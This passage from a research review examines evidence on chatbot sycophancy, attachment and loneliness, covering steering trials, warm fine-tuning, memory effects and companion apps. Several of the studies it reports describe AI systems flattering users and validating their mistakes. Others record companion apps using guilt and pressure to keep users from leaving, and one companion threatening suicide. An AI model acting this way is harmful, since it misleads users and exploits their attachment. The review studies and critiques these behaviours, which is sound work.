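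So a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot seems to do little harm to an average adult's general well-being. But questionnaires about mood and loneliness would miss much of the harm that flattery is thought to do. The man could be cheerful, see his friends as often as before, and still wrongly believe that he owed his sister no apology. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge when they mention reports of mental health crises among vulnerable users.

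The relationship-seeking versions also changed what people thought the chatbot was. Participants moved 14.5 points from "tool" towards "friend" on a 100-point scale. Their impression that AI seems conscious rose by 11.0 points, and their belief that it really is conscious or has feelings rose by 4.9, though a single session had no significant effect on this belief. Most participants still believed that AI wasn't conscious. Because relationship-seeking produces both attachment and anthropomorphism, it is difficult to say which of them causes any further effect.

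### Voluntary heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the form and topic of conversation matter. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

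The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences). In the March 2025 version, users of the voice chatbots appeared less lonely and less dependent than users of text when they used the chatbot for the same length of time. Conversations about personal topics appeared to increase loneliness slightly but reduce dependence.

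Fang and colleagues later revised these results, and their new abstract reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. A weakness in the early analysis may help to explain the change: it held the time spent with the chatbot constant, although the conditions affected that time. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average and text for 4.4, so someone who typed for six minutes was unusually keen, while six minutes of talking was typical. Comparing these two people makes text look worse even if it has no effect. Bulbulia describes this problem of adjusting for something that the treatment has changed.

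The main finding that survived is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. In the March version, they were lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. The coefficients were small, from 0.03 for loneliness to 0.10 for dependence. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, so the evidence on heavy use comes from a small number of people. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, which is little for someone who treats a chatbot as a partner.

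People chose how much to use chatbots, so heavy use could cause loneliness, result from it, or both. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a survey, repeated every four months, that suggests both. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who had increased such use tended to feel more isolated afterwards. This order makes it harder to explain the link only by lonely people choosing to use chatbots, but something else, such as a long illness, could still have caused both the isolation and the chatbot use.

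Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more, and felt more social attraction to it, tended to score higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. The link with trust is relevant to flattery because people are more likely to believe a chatbot's judgement if they trust it. It suggests that the people who rely on a chatbot most are often the least likely to question what it tells them. But an association can't show whether trust leads to dependence, because people who already rely on a chatbot have a motive to think it trustworthy.

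The trial probably missed some of the bond's development, because Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use. The average was then 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and most people were so close to the bottom that the conditions could hardly have reduced their dependence further.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), by Jason Phang and colleagues, pairs this trial with a large-scale analysis of real-world ChatGPT use. The usage data cover people who chose their own topics and habits, but can't show what those habits cause. The trial controlled the conditions, but most participants hadn't sought a relationship with a chatbot, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot.

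### A companion chatbot against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Kirk and colleagues had randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot for the whole month. After 21 days, the 78 remaining Replika users and the 77 remaining players did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought their daily task had affected their relationships.

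With groups of this size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, close to what psychologists call a medium effect. Three weeks with Replika is therefore unlikely to have a large average effect on people's social lives, but the trial could have missed a small one.

Participants who had most wanted company or support on the first day attributed more human qualities to Replika (a correlation of 0.40), and those who attributed more human qualities to it thought it had affected their relationships more (0.52). In a mediation analysis, anthropomorphism accounted for a little over half of the link between wanting company and perceived impact. Loneliness did not predict anthropomorphism. The three-factor theory's "sociality motivation" may thus depend on how actively a person is looking for company rather than how lonely they are.

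Guingrich and Graziano describe anthropomorphism as a possible core part of the mechanism by which chatbots affect human relationships. Their data support a weaker claim:

- The outcome was the participants' own opinion of whether Replika had helped or harmed their relationships. On the separate measure of social health, anthropomorphism made no significant difference.
- People who saw more humanity in the word games also thought that the games had affected their relationships more (0.33). Some participants may simply give high ratings to everything.
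- The researchers didn't assign anthropomorphism at random. People who were getting on well with Replika may have both seen it as more human and thought it beneficial.

Participants who saw Replika as more human also rated its impact more positively, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. They may have benefited, but a flattering chatbot could produce the same ratings while making someone harder to live with, since people told they handled a quarrel well will probably say the conversation helped. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask the participants' family and friends.

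The trial also gives little support to the idea that companion chatbots readily create a habit. Four weeks after it ended, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had continued to play, but only 22% of the Replika users had continued to chat. Similarly, in an older trial that Guingrich and Graziano describe, 118 people had seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks and grew less attracted to it.

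In both trials, however, researchers chose the chatbot and told people to use it, whereas committed users of companion apps chose their own, often when they wanted one. Six of the 65 Replika users who answered the survey were still chatting with it. If a small minority forms lasting bonds while everyone else loses interest, a trial of the general public will mostly measure the loss of interest.

### Trials that change the bond and the flattery together

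Kirk and colleagues showed that a chatbot's behaviour can cause attachment, which no survey could establish. But their steering vector also raised the model's average sycophancy score on standard tests, from 36.9% at a steering strength of $\lambda = -1.5$ to 88.6% at $\lambda = 1.5$. The trials used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, so the difference in sycophancy between participants' chatbots was smaller. Still, participants with a relationship-seeking chatbot probably also heard more agreement, and some of their attachment may have been a response to flattery.

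Sycophancy increased steadily with the dose, whereas attachment peaked at a moderate dose and then fell. This is weak evidence that flattery wasn't the main cause of attachment, because if it were, the most sycophantic version should have produced the strongest bond. However, that version may also have put people off with exaggerated emotion, so the pattern doesn't rule out a substantial effect of flattery at lower doses.

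By contrast, the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* varied how sycophantic the AI was, but not how much it sought a relationship.

Neither design can isolate moderation. A trial in which the bond and the flattery rise together compares people who are attached and flattered with people who are neither. In the regression model, the difference between them is the sum of the coefficients for flattery, attachment and their interaction:

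$$b_1 + b_2 + b_3$$

In the invented example, the difference was 1.8. But it would also be 1.8 if flattery moved everyone by 1.8 points regardless of attachment. A trial that varies only flattery can't separate $b_1$ from $b_3$ unless it measures who was attached at the start.

No published trial appears to have varied the bond and the flattery independently. Steering could make such a trial practical. Researchers could train a second vector for sycophancy and adjust both vectors until each changed one behaviour without changing the score for the other. They could then build four chatbots: friendly and flattering, friendly and candid, reserved and flattering, and reserved and candid.

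Kirk and colleagues have collected some data on influence, which they plan to report separately. Each week, their participants discussed moral dilemmas with the chatbot and talked about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The results should show whether people follow a relationship-seeking chatbot's lead more readily after a month than after one session. They will be less informative about flattery, because persuading people to give money away differs from telling them they were right.

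## How models answer attached or distressed users

Flattery would also do more harm to attached users if chatbots flattered them more often. In the formula for a month's harm, this would raise $p$, the share of conversations in which the chatbot flatters. Most tests of whether they do involve telling the model that the user is sad or lonely. Few involve telling it that the user is fond of it, and the results for distress don't carry over to attachment.

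### Warm models and sad users

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026) that making a model friendlier can make it less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations, instructing it to make them warmer but keep the meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, five models to imitate the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, Qwen, Mistral and two sizes of Llama.

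The original and warm versions of each model then answered questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average, which is less than the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. When the user also stated a false belief, for instance that the capital of France is London, the warm versions' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In an example from a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, models are asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most call it a hoax, but a warm one might call it fascinating that coughing "can sometimes provide relief".

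Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether further training of any kind would have had the same effect. They retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced their average increase in errors only to 6.99 points.

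The cold models are good evidence that the style of the replies caused the errors. But this style included validating language as well as empathy and informality, so the training may have directly taught the models to agree with users to some extent. A friendly style without added validation might cause fewer errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues added a sentence to each question about the user's feelings or relationship with the model, to see how the user's situation affected the models' answers. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the original models.

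| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Closeness to the model | No significant difference from 7.43 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.24 |

Distress and attachment therefore had different effects. Sadness widened the gap by 60%, closeness did not widen it significantly, and deference narrowed it. The deference result is relevant here because attachment theory describes an attachment figure as someone stronger or smarter, so an attached user might well look up to the chatbot.

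The result for closeness is weaker evidence than it looks, because each figure compares a warm model with its original. If an expression of closeness raised both models' errors equally, the gap would stay the same even though a close user would be getting worse answers. A single sentence is also a poor substitute for a bond built over a year of conversations.

### Withholding criticism from lonely users

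Ibrahim and colleagues mostly used questions with a known answer. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), Li, Menon and colleagues instead tested how models judge people's behaviour. They gave seven models 200 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model first judged a post as a story about an unnamed narrator, then answered the same text as a message from the user.

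In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as someone who was unpleasant at college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. A model asked about "the narrator" called this highly unethical. When the post was presented as the user's own story, the model replied more gently that jurors should be impartial. When it was also given a note that the user had been feeling sad lately, it replied that feeling satisfied with the outcome was understandable.

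Between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of the verdicts against the narrator disappeared when the model was addressing the writer. Flattery may not explain all of this difference, because the researchers asked for an evaluation only in the narrator version. The effect of emotion doesn't have this problem, because they measured it by comparing replies to the same message with and without a note about the user's feelings.

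A note that the user was lonely raised the share of missing verdicts by an average of 12.9 points, compared with 10.3 for a note about distress and 7.8 for a note that the user was joyful. More than half of the effect of loneliness may therefore come from giving the model any emotional information about the user, and the rest from loneliness itself.

The models also responded to 400 unpopular opinions. When a model had disagreed with an opinion in the narrator version, adding a note about negative feelings made it more likely to take no position, but it rarely switched to full agreement. For GPT-4o, the note raised the share of responses that took no position in these cases by 57.9 percentage points, although GPT-4o had disagreed with only about 38 of the 400 opinions in that version.

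If the man who called his sister selfish tells a chatbot that he has been lonely, this evidence suggests the chatbot may talk about how much the evening hurt without saying whether he was right to send the message. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so avoiding the question can still flatter him.

Claude's answers hardly changed when a background note described the user's mood, but when the user said directly that they were distressed, the share of answers without a verdict rose by 16 percentage points.

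### Depressive symptoms in real chat histories

The best evidence that models don't treat unhappy people differently comes from real conversations. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 766 people who had also completed a questionnaire on depressive symptoms. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how uncritically ChatGPT had agreed with them in all their conversations about health and a sample of their other conversations.

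The average was 1.58 for the 195 people with at least moderate symptoms and 1.42 for everyone else. The difference was no longer significant after Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for the topic, the version of ChatGPT, the date and the participant's characteristics. They conclude that ChatGPT is generally not more sycophantic towards people with more symptoms, but that these people more often have conversations in which validation is common. They sought support in about 11.3% of their conversations, compared with 5.3% for other participants.

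This null result does not rule out the original difference of 0.16. The adjusted estimate was 0.06 with a standard error of 0.07, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.19. The adjusted analysis also counted every conversation equally, whereas the original counted every person equally, so the adjustment is not the only difference between them.

Adjusting for topic also changes the question to whether two people who start the same conversation get different answers. But if unhappy people bring more quarrels to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT agrees more in conversations about quarrels, unhappy people hear more agreement even if it answers everyone the same way. The unadjusted difference, which is small, is closer to what $p$ measures.

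Sehgal and colleagues' results are compatible with Li and colleagues'. In Li and colleagues' tests, the model always had information about how the user felt. But a person with depressive symptoms may ask for help with a spreadsheet without mentioning the symptoms, which leaves the model with nothing to respond to.

### Simulated users who grow attached

Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, came closer to testing attachment itself. They had Claude Sonnet 4 play four invented users, including a recently widowed retiree called Ray, in conversations of up to 12 turns with eight models. Each conversation began with something ordinary, such as homework or small talk. The simulated user then gradually began to see the chatbot as a person, grow attached to it, depend on it, or do all three. In a control condition, the user did none of these.

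For attachment, the user first expressed appreciation that went beyond the chatbot's usefulness, then claimed a genuine connection, and finally treated it as one of the most important relationships in their life. The simulated user had instructions to keep going even when the chatbot pushed back. Five repetitions of each combination produced 800 transcripts. Two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 (which had also played the users), each scored every reply on seven signs of reinforcement, from 0 (maintains a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the bond), with 1 as neutral.

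The table shows the average scores that Claude Sonnet 4, the primary judge, gave across all conditions, including the control.

| Provider | Models and scores |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.14; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.26 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano: 0.39; GPT-5: 0.40 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.80; Gemini 3 Flash: 0.82 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast: 0.82; an older fast version of Grok: 0.99 |

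Models from different providers differed much more than models from the same provider, which suggests that training choices matter more here than model size. The averages also understate how far some conversations went. When the user escalated in all three ways, Gemini 3 Flash and both Grok models scored above 1.5 by the twelfth turn, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. Gemini told Ray that he wasn't "just a session of data" to it, and Grok told another user to "come to me first".

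Claude and GPT-5.2 ranked the eight models in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.98), which reduces the concern that Claude, an Anthropic model, gave Anthropic's models the best scores out of bias. The highest model's score was seven times the lowest's when Claude was the judge, but only 2.4 times when GPT-5.2 was, because Claude gave 52.4% of replies a score of 0 and GPT-5.2 gave only 8.9% a 0.

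The two judges also disagreed about whether escalation had an effect. Singh and colleagues made 24 comparisons, each between one kind of escalation and the control. Claude's scores showed a significant increase in reinforcement in 22 of them, and GPT-5.2's in 12. In seven, the judges' scores moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.2's reinforcement scores for both Claude models fell slightly as the user escalated. No human scored the transcripts, so it is unclear which judge was right. The ranking of providers is fairly reliable, but the claim that every model reinforces attachment when a user escalates depends on the choice of judge.

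Singh and colleagues describe two related tests. INTIMA, by Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and colleagues, sends models 368 single messages like those people write to AI companions. Replies that reinforced companionship outnumbered those that set boundaries. AnthroBench, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, runs five-turn conversations in which the simulated user applies no pressure. For 9 of the 14 human-like behaviours it covers, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn, so a test of only the first reply would miss much of this behaviour. One human-like reply also made another more likely.

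Work by Christina Lu and colleagues may help to explain why models change during a conversation. As Singh and colleagues recount, Lu's team found a direction in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to its default character as an assistant, much as Kirk and colleagues found one for relationship-seeking. Models moved away from this default when they were pressed to reflect on their own nature and when emotionally vulnerable users confided in them. An attached user may well send both kinds of message. Li and colleagues, describing the same work, write that the further a model drifts, the more susceptible it becomes to giving harmful answers. However, a model can drift from its default character without agreeing with the user about anything.

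### Reinforcing a bond and agreeing with a falsehood

A chatbot that tells a user it will always be there for him reinforces the bond. If it tells him he was right to call his sister selfish, it flatters him. Singh and colleagues point out that a chatbot can do either without the other. A model can accept a false mathematical claim without showing affection, or offer more closeness than the user asked for without endorsing any mistake.

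Reinforcing attachment and affirming a false belief overlap when the belief is about the chatbot itself. If a user says the chatbot loves her and it agrees, the reply strengthens her attachment and affirms a claim she has no good evidence for. CoMPASS would classify this as accepting anthropomorphism.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, steering a model towards relationship-seeking raised its scores on standard tests of sycophancy. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model would also agree more about other matters once an attached user had coaxed it into expressing affection. CoMPASS could test this with little extra work. At the end of each conversation, the simulated user would describe the birthday quarrel and ask for a verdict, and researchers would compare the verdicts from the attachment conversations with those from the control conversations.

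Without such a test, the evidence that models flatter attached users more is indirect. Models often reinforce attachment, and they often avoid criticizing distressed people. A model would probably avoid criticizing a user who is both attached and distressed, whether or not the attachment also had an effect.

### Memory and long histories

Attachment could increase flattery even if models never respond directly to the attachment. Many chatbots store details about a user and add them to later conversations, and people who talk to a chatbot every evening give it more details to store.

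*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* collected two weeks of ordinary chats from 38 American students. Five models then gave advice on ten quarrels in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. The table shows how much more often each model failed to suggest that the poster had done anything wrong when it also received a student's full chat history or a short profile based on it.

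| Model | Full history (points) | Profile (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | No significant change | No significant change |

The profile contained less information than the history but had a larger effect on three models. It came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have made the models more likely to agree. Llama also became 15 points more agreeable after long texts unrelated to the user, so part of its increase did not come from information about the student.

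*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found that memory can also lead a model to adopt a user's mistakes. The researchers work for Writer, a company that sells AI software. In their tests, a simulated user expressed a mistaken view in a short conversation, and a model later answered a question on the same subject, using either the whole conversation or notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The researchers counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer for the user's mistaken one.

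On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation, and between 18.1% and 41.2% of the time when given notes from the three memory systems. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with the memory system Mem0. The increases were much smaller on scientific and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

The notes seem to keep what the user believed but lose the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant in the first conversation had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. So a chatbot might tell the man that he was unfair, note only that he thinks his sister is selfish, and side with him a month later.

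With notes in memory, the model followed the user's view whether that view was right or wrong. When the user was right and the model's first answer to a moral question was wrong, the notes led the model to the correct answer in 72–87% of cases.

Other results are mixed:

- *PersistBench* (2026) found that switching memory off reduced sycophancy substantially in five models, though about 30% of replies still failed the test.
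- *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalised replies to Reddit posts about quarrels contained more emotional validation and more hedging. They weren't more likely to accept the writer's framing or clear the writer of responsibility.
- *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment by a researcher named Prasad, with 80,433 trials on six models. A longer conversation reliably changed sycophancy only in the smaller models. Whether the earlier turns had agreed with the user or corrected them mattered much more.

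Prasad's result suggests that a long relationship with a chatbot is a problem mainly if the chatbot has been agreeable. A year of candid conversations might make it more candid. These experiments show that memory can increase agreement. They don't show that chatbots agree more with attached users, because none compared attached users' histories with equally long histories from unattached users.

### Which results apply to newer models

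The five models in the *Nature* study all date from 2024, as do four of the seven that Li and colleagues tested (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5). Their error rates aren't reliable estimates for current chatbots. The models in CoMPASS were available for free in April 2026, so its ranking of providers is more recent, but a single new release could change it.

Older models still matter for companion apps. Ibrahim and colleagues expect many developers of these apps to keep using simple fine-tuning of the kind they used in their study, and a small company can do this with an old open model.

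Newer models haven't consistently done better. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 dropped 40.6% of its critical verdicts when it addressed the writer, more than any other model except Llama. GPT-5.1 was unaffected by the students' profiles, but the later GPT-5.2 was often swayed by notes from a memory system. Those two experiments used different questions, so the contrast doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

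### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps make it harder for users to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play users of six companion apps. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the companion's reply. They did this 200 times for each app.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described grabbing the user's arm. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The 37.4% excludes the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and never used such pressure. The audit dates from 2025, and companies may have changed their apps since.

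De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. People who got a plain farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, people sent an average of 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. Curiosity explained much of this effect, while angry replies from participants explained part of the effect of more forceful tactics. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase.

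These tactics don't depend on a bond. The apps used them on new accounts after four exchanges, and in another experiment, hinting that the companion had more to say worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. But ten extra minutes is a poor substitute for months of attachment, which might make guilt more effective. Committed users are also probably more exposed, because a companion can only resist a goodbye if the user says one. Users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of real conversations with companions, but in more than half of the longest ones.

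Pressure to stay is different from flattery, and 80 extra seconds is little time, but the pressure matters more if people return to a companion that also agrees with them. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman said that if she described a problem with her boyfriend, her companion would tell her that she was right and he was wrong. Another told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often.

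These are the people the theory is about, but a study of 16 volunteers with no comparison group can't show whether their companions flattered them more than they would have flattered anyone else. Not every companion flattered its user, either. One told a woman she looked like an idiot, objected to the dress she had chosen for a party, and threatened to kill itself when she tried to end the relationship.

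## Whether flattery weakens ties to people who would disagree

Flattery does less damage if somebody else soon contradicts it. In the formula for a month's harm, $c$ is the share of the effect that other people undo, and a chatbot could lower $c$ in several ways. The man who called his sister selfish might see less of his friends. He might see them just as often but not mention the quarrel, because he has already talked it through with the chatbot. Or he might mention it and feel that they understand him less well than the chatbot did.

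Flattery can do harm this way only if a user's friends would have disagreed with him, and researchers have hardly measured how often friends do. The people who found fault with the writers in Cheng and colleagues' studies were strangers on Reddit. A friend hears one side of the story, as a chatbot does, and has more reason than a stranger to be kind.

### What people want from friends and from AI

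Lujain Ibrahim, who also led the study of warm models, examined this route with another team in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The team ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States, recording its hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. They then rated how important four kinds of support would be from either someone close to them or an AI. In the second study, 391 people discussed such a situation with a sycophantic or a neutral version of GPT-4o, then rated the support they received. The neutral version presented several perspectives without taking a side, and a further step removed any validating language from its replies. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

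| Support | Wanted from a close person rather than AI | Received from sycophantic rather than neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do next | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and new perspectives | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

Flattery therefore gives people what they particularly want from those close to them, without making the advice seem more informative. But people who go to a friend for validation may often get it. In that case the chatbot replaces one sympathetic listener with another, and $c$ was never very high.

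In the third study, 592 people named the person they would normally ask for advice, discussed their situation with one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). The second result is more relevant here because people who feel they have talked enough may never give a friend the chance to disagree. Both effects are small, and the researchers didn't check whether people went on to have the conversation.

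### Three weeks of advice

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. They discussed questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement with such decisions could do harm.

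Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They still leaned towards people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). This doesn't necessarily mean that participants were corrected less. The gap could be smaller because they were more inclined to ask the chatbot but no less inclined to ask friends and family, and someone who asks both still hears what friends and family think.

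Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. Their average was 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20).

The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate change, to find out why advice-seeking shifted. Of the 0.37-point shift, 0.22 points (59%) passed through feeling understood by the chatbot, 0.18 (48%) through finding the conversations helpful, and 0.13 (34%) through feeling good. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. Greater certainty did not explain the shift, and participants with the sycophantic chatbot were not significantly more certain of their views than those with the neutral one.

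So the man might go back to the chatbot because he felt understood, whether or not it had convinced him that he was right. People also seek understanding from attachment figures, so a bond could plausibly strengthen this effect. The chatbots in the trial forgot each conversation after it ended, which left little basis for a bond, yet participants felt slightly more understood as the weeks passed. As in the earlier mediation analyses, however, the researchers did not randomly assign the intermediate step, in this case feeling understood, so people who liked their chatbot may have reported both feeling understood and wanting its advice.

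Satisfaction seems to have fallen partly because people compared the chatbot with the people in their lives. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. This narrower gap accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. The rest was more than half of the effect, though it was no longer statistically significant.

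Feeling understood mattered again in the fifth study, in which 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels. The 54.6% who preferred the sycophantic one were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### What did not change

Ibrahim and colleagues had named four main outcomes for the three-week trial in advance, and only the shift in advice-seeking was significant. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one had no significant effect on the other three:

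- how well people felt understood by other people (d = −0.08)
- intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that one may be wrong (0.01)
- rating oneself as better than the average person (0.06)

The fall in social satisfaction was on a measure the researchers had labelled exploratory. Time spent with others, the most relevant measure of whether flattery isolates people, hardly differed between the groups (d = −0.03). If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error is roughly 0.15. The trial is good evidence against a large withdrawal from others within three weeks, but it could have missed a small one.

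In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot. This result strengthens the earlier suspicion that criticism produced part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

These results suggest that flattery changes how people feel about their relationships before it changes how they act in them. The man would see his friends as often as before but find them a little less satisfying to talk to. A longer trial would be needed to show whether he would eventually confide in them less.

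### Two weeks without AI

Ibrahim and colleagues mainly compared two groups that used a chatbot on the same schedule. That comparison can show that flattery does little to increase how much a chatbot replaces time with people, but not whether using a chatbot at all replaces such time. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does by paying 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

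Compared with the one-day group, people who abstained for two weeks became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and met others in person more often (by 0.18). The difference in loneliness lasted at least two weeks after they could use AI again. When asked how their social life had changed, 42.3% described little or no change, but 7.7% mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI for.

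This is the best causal evidence that AI takes the place of some human contact, but participants knew which group they were in, and about 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the other. It also isn't evidence about flattery, because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of ringing his mother loses a chance to mention the quarrel to her, even if the chatbot never flatters him.

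### Confiding in invented characters

Users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, are closer to the people this argument is about. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 of them in the United States. An earlier version was titled *The Rise of AI Companions*. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using the site, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot.

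People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and more willing to share personal matters with them. In a regression model, people who used chatbots mainly for companionship also had lower well-being, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

The link between companionship use and well-being varied with how much users confided. According to the coefficients, companionship users who were one standard deviation above average in disclosure scored 0.66 points lower on well-being than other users who disclosed as much. Those one standard deviation below average scored about 0.1 points higher than other users who disclosed as little. This pattern appeared only when the researchers defined companionship by people's stated main reason for use. When they used people's descriptions of the relationship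 instead, the interaction was not significant.

Confiding in other people usually goes with closeness and well-being, so the result could mean that confiding in a chatbot does not bring the usual benefit. It could equally mean that people in trouble have more to confide. Zhang and colleagues analysed chats donated by some users and found that 60.8% of the highly personal conversations were about emotional distress.

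### One year later

In the follow-up study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues invited 1,182 Character.AI users back after about a year. Only 439 (37.1%) took part, largely because 59.5% of the original group were no longer active on the recruitment platform. The most intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this statistically but acknowledge that they can't remove all the bias.

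People who used chatbots more intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The standardised coefficients were −0.17 for the first link and 0.14 for the second. Multiplying them gives the size of the whole pathway:

$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

A person one standard deviation above average in chatbot use would thus have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower because they spend less time with others. Zhang and colleagues' estimates suggest that this explains a quarter to a third of the link between chatbot use and low well-being, although they write that it "mainly" explains the link. The fraction is this small because the part of the link that doesn't pass through time with others was −0.06. That part was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that it is zero.

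The researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so the order of events is unknown. The first survey offers little help because chatbot use a year earlier had no significant direct link with well-being once the researchers accounted for current use and earlier well-being.

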